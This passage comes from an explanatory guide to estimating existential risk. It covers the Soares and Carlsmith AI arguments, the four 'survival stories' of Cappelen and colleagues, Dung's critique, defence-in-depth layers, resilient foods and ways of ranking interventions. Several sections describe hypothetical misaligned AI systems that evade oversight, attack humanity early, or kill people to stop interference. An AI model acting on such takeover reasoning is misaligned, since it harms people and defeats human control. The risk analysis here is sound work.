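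Two further concessions raise the estimated chance of survival. The conditions are partly substitutes, because a good enough technical solution might make coordination or a well-run organisation less important. Humanity might also avoid the problem, for example by learning to run detailed copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI. Soares considers such alternatives unlikely, and brain emulation would bring its own dangers.

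His evidence about competence comes largely from Covid. In his account, the US government responded by banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, so he doubts that an early AI disaster would lead to a sensible response. Carlsmith had considered different precedents. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, fewer states have acquired nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and scientists have not gone on to clone people. These cases show that societies can give up a technology, though companies and armies lost very little by giving up human cloning. Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination too, citing climate change as a reason.

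One of the readers who challenged Soares's premises said he had left out a crucial one, that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity if it tried. An AI can do things its makers don't want without being able to end civilisation. A defender of the argument predicted that at least one early AGI would be capable enough to defeat humanity, counting as "early" any system built within five years of the first that could do all the work of human engineers in some hard science. This prediction is about capabilities, so someone could accept or reject it without changing their view of alignment.

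Other critics expect a failed AI attack to improve humanity's chances of surviving later ones. If an AI killed ten million people before anyone stopped it, governments would probably tighten security and fund more safety research, or ban further development. Supporters of Soares's view reply that if one system doesn't end the world, someone will build a more capable one. The critics answer that the later system would face stronger defences, so the outcome depends on whether defences improve faster than capabilities.

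Whether a failed attack helps also depends on why the AI attacked early. It might have expected more powerful systems to overtake it soon. If those systems would also be misaligned, the warning would leave little time to act, and if they would be aligned, humanity would soon have had strong protection anyway. An early attack is therefore most useful as a warning when the AI attacks by mistake or out of impatience and the more dangerous systems are still years away.

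Adding the probabilities of separate routes can also produce the reverse error, an overestimate. If ten mutually exclusive routes to disaster each have a 1% chance and an expert gives each 3%, the expert's total is 30% instead of 10%. Detailed lists can encourage such overestimates, as they did with Hill's search planners.

### Four survival stories

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with two claims, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of them. The paper describes four ways one of the claims could be false and gives reasons to doubt each.

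- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. But large numbers of AI systems with roughly human abilities might be dangerous even if no one ever built a superintelligence.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research. Every country would have to resist the advantages of continuing, and the ban would have to last.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. Competition for resources and human attempts to control AI could both create conflict.
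- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity. Developers might be tempted to give up a little control in return for much more power.

Cappelen and colleagues compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. A disaster gets through only if the holes in all four slices line up. Let T, C, A and O stand for the failure of the technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Then:

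P(destruction) = P(T) × P(C given T) × P(A given T and C) × P(O given T, C and A)

The table gives the estimates that the paper works out for five imaginary people. The first four rows show the chance that each story succeeds if the stories above it fail.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
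| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The paper also considers someone who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, and reports a risk between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316. The pessimist's estimated chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's, but the paper mistakenly applies that factor to their chances of survival. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34.4%, a difference of a factor of about three. The same disagreement can therefore look enormous or modest depending on which outcome someone reports.

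Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They reason that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will exist. To keep the total risk below 5%, alignment and oversight together would then need more than a 75% chance of succeeding. The argument identifies what someone with a lower estimate has to believe, without showing that the belief is unreasonable.

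In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that the paper doesn't substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI would enter a destructive conflict with humanity, since states also have conflicting goals but rarely destroy one another. In their published reply, the authors grant the general point but say that deterrence between states depends on roughly comparable power, which humanity might not have against a superintelligence. They add that they argued only that successful alignment is less likely, not that failure is certain.

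Svarc's objection could greatly change the total. A reader who ruled out both plateaus, but gave alignment a 90% chance and oversight 50%, would get a risk of 5%. Readers who thought a plateau was possible would get a lower figure. The 5% minimum therefore depends on how strong the case against confidence in alignment is.

Correlation affects these estimates too. The paper says that the challenges to the four stories are structurally independent, but later says that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, for example because an AI in conflict with humanity is harder to monitor. If each story's 50% chance came from the same mix of careful and careless worlds as before, the moderate optimist's risk would rise from 6.25% to 32.8%.

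### Dung's objection and the replies

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the four stories may leave out ways of surviving. His main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned and beyond human control. None can take over because the others would stop it. The original paper treats this as an unusual form of oversight, even though people are not detecting or disabling anything.

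Dung doesn't think that defining oversight more broadly, or adding a fifth story called "any other way of surviving", would fix the estimate, although either change would make the list logically complete. An expert who has never considered a balance between AI systems can't have allowed for it when estimating the probability of oversight, and has little basis for assigning a probability to "any other way". If the omitted routes matter, the method overestimates the risk, so Dung treats its result as an upper bound.

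Arguments such as Carlsmith's have the opposite weakness, because they may leave out ways humanity could be destroyed. Dung treats their results as lower bounds and recommends using both methods to find a range. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

In reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept a balance between AI systems as a fifth survival story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by considering whether the friend might fall ill, go to a better party or have a babysitter cancel. The friend may have other reasons to stay away, but an estimate based on the usual ones will rarely be far wrong.

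The comparison would be more convincing if humanity had lived through many encounters with powerful AI. People know the usual reasons for missing a party because they have seen friends miss parties, but they have no similar record for survival stories, and a single commentary has added a fifth. If the new story has a 20% chance when the other four fail, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25% to 5%, and a higher chance would take it below the paper's minimum.

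It is uncertain how much protection a balance would offer. The reply gives a simple model in which the chance that any one AI is aligned equals the share of aligned systems in a large population. If both were 30%, a figure chosen here for illustration, humanity would have a 30% chance of surviving under a single dominant AI. In a large population that settled its differences by bargaining, the aligned systems would get about 30% of resources, and humanity would survive. But the systems might fight instead, the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone, or the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their abilities.

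The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises the opposite problem by questioning the formula's assumption that any one successful story is enough. A technical plateau would stop the development of superintelligence, but widespread use of weaker AI could still make institutions fragile, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. The authors reply that such a case wouldn't count as a technical plateau, because the AI would have proved powerful enough to destroy humanity over a longer period. That keeps the formula correct but makes the condition for a technical plateau stricter, so experts who had pictured only a halt to progress should lower their probability for it.

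Neither bound is guaranteed, because both assume that the individual probabilities are right. The true risk may be higher than the upper bound if an expert is too optimistic about alignment. It may also be below Carlsmith's lower bound if his premises deserve lower probabilities than he gave them, even though he left some routes out.

### Reconcile the two answers

Carlsmith's original 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are similar figures for different risks. Carlsmith's estimate ends in 2070 and covers only AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. The survival stories cover a few thousand years and include destruction through misuse. In them, humanity also counts as surviving if AI systems take political control but leave people free to run their own lives, which Carlsmith might count as disempowerment.

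To compare the two approaches, an analyst has to use the same endpoint for both. In the invented example below, the endpoint is that AI has led to human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 1 January 2101. One group of experts describes what must go wrong for this to happen, and a separate but similar group describes what must go right to avoid it.

Each probability in a chain must assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a developer has noticed several safety problems only after they caused trouble. An expert estimating the chance that the developer will catch the next one in time should take that record into account rather than rely on a general impression of how careful developers are.

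The analyst then converts the second group's answers into chances of failure, so that matching steps stand side by side.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Asked what must go wrong | Asked what must go right |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely powerful AI exists | 90% | 85% |
| Some systems have goals that conflict with human survival or control | 40% | 60% |
| People fail to detect and stop them | 50% | 65% |
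| Other AI systems fail to restrain them | Not considered | 75% |
| People never regain control | 60% | Not considered |
| Product of the answers given | 10.8% | 24.9% |

Each group overlooked a way to survive. If the first group accepts the 75% for restraint by other systems and the second accepts the 60% for never regaining control, their estimates fall to 8.1% and 14.9%. Both groups also left out disasters without misaligned AI, such as deliberate misuse or a voluntary transfer of power that nobody can reverse. If they agree that such disasters add 2 percentage points in cases the table doesn't cover, the estimates rise to 10.1% and 16.9%.

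The largest remaining disagreement is about conflicting goals. The first group might have pictured one careful company, while the second might have pictured every developer in the world having to succeed. If they discuss this and settle on 50%, the totals become 12.1% and 14.4%. The remaining difference comes mainly from their estimates of how likely people are to detect and stop a dangerous system. If further discussion doesn't change those estimates, the analyst should report both totals and name that step as the main reason they differ.

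Some gaps between estimates will stay much wider. Carlsmith's revised estimate is above 10% and Soares's is above 90%, and they disagree about how well people would respond to early failures. Averaging 10% and 90% would give 50%, which neither has defended, and would obscure the disagreement they would need to settle.

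## Choose what to prevent

One analyst may put the risk of a catastrophe at 10% and another at 90%, yet they may agree on which measure would reduce it most. To identify that measure, they need to know how the scenarios are connected as well as how likely each one is.

### Block a scenario or remove its cause

In the earlier example, five scenarios each have a 10% probability, and any one of them is enough to reach the endpoint. If they share a cause, it is a lasting breakdown of cooperation between the great powers. Suppose one of the five is an engineered pandemic, and a new vaccine blocks it completely but changes nothing else.

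| What changes | Total if independent | Total with the strong shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.0% | 23.9% |
| The vaccine blocks one scenario | 34.4% | 22.1% |
| Other measures block two more | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Diplomacy removes the shared cause | Does not apply | 6.1% |

With the shared cause, the vaccine lowers the total by only 1.8 percentage points. During a breakdown, each of the other four scenarios still has a 45% probability, so there is a 91% chance that at least one of them occurs. Reducing the probability of a breakdown from 20% to 18% would lower the total by as much as the perfect vaccine does.

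Blocking a scenario becomes more valuable as fewer remain. When the five scenarios share a cause, blocking them one after another lowers the total by 1.8, 2.5, 3.7, 5.9 and 10 points. A programme that works through the list may therefore seem disappointing for years before it delivers most of its benefit. That benefit may never arrive if the list is incomplete, because an overlooked sixth scenario could still occur during a breakdown.

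### Blocking a scenario and learning that it won't occur

Suppose there is no vaccine, but the analyst learns that the pandemic will not occur. If the scenarios are independent, the total falls to 34.4%, the same as with the vaccine. With the shared cause, it falls to 15.4%, compared with 22.1% with the vaccine.

The difference arises because a century without the pandemic is more likely to be one in which the great powers cooperate. The pandemic fails to occur in 55% of centuries with a breakdown and in 98.75% of those without one. Learning that it won't occur therefore lowers the probability of a breakdown:

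0.2 × 0.55 / 0.9 = 12.2%

The other four scenarios become less likely too. The vaccine doesn't reduce those other risks, because it stops the pandemic whether or not the great powers cooperate.

If the scenarios were mutually exclusive, blocking one would lower the total probability from 50% to 40%, provided nothing took its place. Learning that one won't occur would lower it only to 44.4%, because the other four would each become slightly more likely.

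An expert who hears "What would the risk be if we ruled out a pandemic?" could answer either question. The analyst should instead describe the preventive measure: "What would the risk be if everyone had a perfect vaccine and nothing else had changed?"

### Layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the ways to stop an extinction into three layers. *Prevention* makes a catastrophe less likely to begin, *response* makes it less likely to become global, and *resilience* makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction. A risk has to get past all three, so its probability is a product:

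p = c × g × e

The probability of extinction from a catastrophe is p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that the catastrophe begins, g is the probability that it then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any of the three factors halves p, however large or small that factor is. Suppose c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 2%, so p is 0.2%. Cutting c by one percentage point lowers p to 0.19%, while cutting e by one point lowers it to 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people could halve the most times with the money available.

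For a large asteroid, they think g is close to 100% and very hard to reduce, because the damage is global almost at once. The money should therefore go to finding and deflecting asteroids and to securing food supplies. Where all three layers can be improved, a large budget is best spread across them, because the cheapest improvements in each eventually run out. A small budget may do more good in a single layer.

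The paper classifies five example scenarios by how they get past each layer. In plainer words, they look like this:

| Scenario | How it begins | How it becomes global | How it ends humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Natural event | The first damage is already global | Crops fail |
| Nuclear war after a false alarm | Accident | A few people can launch many weapons | Crops fail |
| Proxy war that turns nuclear | Deliberate conflict | A few people can launch many weapons | Civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster kills the survivors |
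| Terrorists release a pathogen | Malice | Infection spreads from person to person | People carry it everywhere |
| An AI agent improves itself rapidly | Nobody foresaw the danger | One advance gives it great power | It kills people to stop them interfering |

Reading down a column helps identify measures that cover several scenarios. Better control over nuclear launches could stop both wars before they became global, though it would not help against an asteroid. Securing food would help after the asteroid or the false alarm. Shelters might protect people from the pathogen, but an AI agent trying to leave no survivors could plan for shelters.

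Some underlying conditions, such as poor global governance, weaken all the layers. This makes them shared causes even if they could never kill everyone themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a small-scale example from the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the airport where they crashed, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway.

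### Food and recovery after the sky darkens

Diplomacy can prevent a nuclear war but not a volcanic eruption. A food supply that needed little sunlight would help after either.

Suppose that a war has a 2% chance of darkening the sky this century and an eruption has a 1% chance, that the two never coincide, and that emergency food supplies fail half the time in both cases. The chance of worldwide famine is then 1.5%. Halving the chance that the supplies fail lowers it to 0.75%. Governments would have to prevent three quarters of such wars to get the same reduction without improving the supplies. But preventing a war also saves the people who would have died in the explosions, so comparing measures only by their effect on famine undervalues preventing war.

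*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) models a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, thirty times as much as in the Exeter simulation. According to a summary of the study, the world's population could be fed by rapidly expanding *resilient foods*, which people can produce despite the lost sunlight, and keeping global trade going. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* reports that such foods could technically provide adequate diets with current technology. It found no life-threatening deficiencies, but it assumed an effective response in which production expanded rapidly.

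*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, considers cold-tolerant crops such as wheat and canola but leaves out potatoes because frost damages their leaves. It also mentions seaweed, greenhouses, paper mills converted to make sugar from wood, and factories that turn natural gas into protein. If people refused to eat the protein, farmers could feed it to hens for eggs.

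Trade is a weak point in such plans. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a network model and finds that the food trade withstands small shocks but not large ones. Many countries would lose between 50% and 100% of their food imports after a severe loss of sunlight, and most would lose 25% to 50% after a global loss of electricity and other infrastructure. *Resilient Foods for Preventing Global Famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews measures for both kinds of disaster. The same measure may not suit both, since a factory that makes protein from gas needs power.

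In *Resilience to Global Food Supply Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues (2015) agree that a more resilient food supply can reduce the risk of global catastrophe, but they think making it as resilient as possible would be unwise because that would take resources from other aims, including prevention.

If the food runs out and civilisation collapses, recovery is the last barrier. Shelters, seed stores and manuals for rebuilding basic industries could support it. Their value depends on how likely a collapse is to be permanent, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an open question. If survivors would almost certainly rebuild anyway, these measures would remove little risk. They also would not help people who are well fed but permanently controlled by AI systems.

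### AI systems and the pressure to compete

Critch makes a similar comparison for AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. One approach is to make sure every AI system strongly prefers not to marginalise or destroy humanity. The other is to reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

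He warns that changing one system or company at a time may not be enough, and may even be harder than changing how they all interact. In his example of the walk to a restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group. The Flash War stories offer a similar choice between better sensors, which would make false alarms rarer, and an agreement not to retaliate immediately, which would make false alarms less dangerous whatever their cause.

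But Critch says more work is needed to establish how much competition is tolerable in each industry, and what would convince companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative. Until someone does this work, nobody can estimate what the measure would cost or tell whether it had succeeded.

In the discussion below his post, Critch argued that companies already have strong reasons to make AI systems do what they want, so an additional researcher would achieve more by working on how companies and countries could reach agreements. One critic replied that most of the risk would disappear if AI systems were reasonably well aligned with their users. If the critic is right, better alignment methods are a general measure too, because they would protect against every version of the Production Web even though developers would apply them to one system at a time.

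### The case for specific measures

Chin uses two kinds of analysis to find measures against AI risks. Sorting risks by features such as intent suggests measures that apply to a whole class of risks. For example, checking who a company's customers are could help against many kinds of deliberate misuse. Mapping a single pathway suggests measures for that pathway alone. There are three good reasons to fund specific measures as well as general ones, even though the five-scenario example may seem to favour general ones.

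Shared causes may be hard to change. Researchers know how to find dangerous asteroids, but nobody has a reliable method for keeping the great powers on good terms for a century. Suppose a diplomatic programme would halve the chance of a breakdown if it worked, but has only a one-in-five chance of working. Its expected effect is 1.8 percentage points, the same as the vaccine's. Trying to change a shared cause can also create new dangers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that global coordination can make countries more dependent on one another, which can increase systemic risk if they manage it badly.

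A general measure may also fail against every scenario at once, but if failures are pure chance, it can still lower the total risk more than separate measures would. One measure with a 50% chance of stopping all five scenarios lowers the total from 23.9% to 11.9%. Five separate measures, each with an independent 50% chance of stopping one scenario, lower it only to 16.9%, because several scenarios often occur together and disaster then follows if any of the measures against them fails.

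It matters much more if the shared cause also disables the measure. Suppose an international emergency stockpile would stop 90% of disasters when the great powers cooperate but only 10% when they don't. They cooperate in 80% of centuries, so the stockpile works 74% of the time on average. An analyst who reduced 23.9% by 74% would expect a total of 6.2%. But most of the disasters happen during breakdowns, and the true total is 17.6%:

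0.2 × 0.950 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.061 × 0.1 = 17.6%

A food plan that relied on world trade could fail in the same way after a war between the great powers. Local food production might be worth more, even if it fed fewer people in good times.

Independent hazards add to the risk whatever happens to the shared cause. Suppose the analyst discovers a sixth scenario, also with a 10% probability, that has nothing to do with great-power cooperation. It raises the total from 23.9% to 31.5%. Blocking it would lower the total by 7.6 percentage points, while blocking one of the original five would now lower it by only 1.6. A specific measure is therefore most valuable against a scenario that does not depend on the causes the others share.

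### Scenario probabilities and fields of work

Maxime Riché used the survey by Clarke and colleagues to compare fields of research, matching each scenario with a field that would make it less likely. He concluded that work on cooperation was only half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. He found this surprising and asked whether it made sense.

Clarke doubted it, partly because the scenarios overlapped and the respondents had been very uncertain. He thought comparing broad fields made little sense and comparing specific plans would be much more useful. Riché replied that uncertainty could be a reason to support several fields, and that comparing fields took much less effort than comparing plans. He added that he meant only the size of the problem each field addressed, not how neglected it was or how easy progress would be.

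A hypothetical comparison shows why those omissions matter. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined share of 50%. Suppose war has a share of 15% and doesn't overlap with them. Matching fields to scenarios would make alignment look more than three times as important as cooperation. But an international agreement that prevented 40% of the wars and 10% of the misalignment catastrophes would prevent 11% of all AI catastrophes, while a research project that prevented 10% of the misalignment catastrophes would prevent 5%. Riché's method is a reasonable way to decide which fields to look at first, but it can't show which plan to fund.

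### A procedure for comparing measures

Convergence Analysis points out that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but that most will work only in some. The procedure below compares measures that work in different scenarios. The costs and chances of success are invented.

1. **Calculate the risk without any new measure.** Fix the endpoint and its date, and model what the scenarios share. Here the total is 23.9%.
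2. **State which numbers each measure changes.** The vaccine reduces one scenario to zero. Diplomacy halves the chance of a breakdown, and the stockpile stops some disasters after they begin.
3. **Allow for substitution.** If attackers who can no longer use the pathogen turn to another method, the vaccine may raise the probability of a second scenario during a breakdown from 45% to 55%. Its benefit falls from 1.8 points to 1.4.
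4. **Estimate feasibility.** This is the chance that someone carries out the measure and that it then works as described.
5. **Check how long the measure lasts.** A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century, as Convergence Analysis notes, so a measure that stops working after ten years may do little about an endpoint dated 2101.
6. **Divide by cost.** After choosing one measure, repeat the calculation, because each choice changes the value of the rest.

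| Measure | Reduction if it works | Feasibility | Expected reduction | Cost | Reduction per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 1.4 points | 90% | 1.3 points | $2 billion | 0.65 points |
| Diplomacy | 8.9 points | 20% | 1.8 points | $6 billion | 0.30 points |
| Stockpile | 6.3 points | 50% | 3.1 points | $10 billion | 0.31 points |

The vaccine is the best option to fund first, although it would achieve the least if every option succeeded. The analyst should then check which assumptions could change this ranking. Diplomacy would be the better choice if its chance of success were above about 44%, so historians and diplomats could help by judging whether that chance is closer to 20% or 50%. If the five scenarios were independent and a breakdown had no effect on them, diplomacy would achieve nothing and the vaccine would be worth up to 6.6 points.
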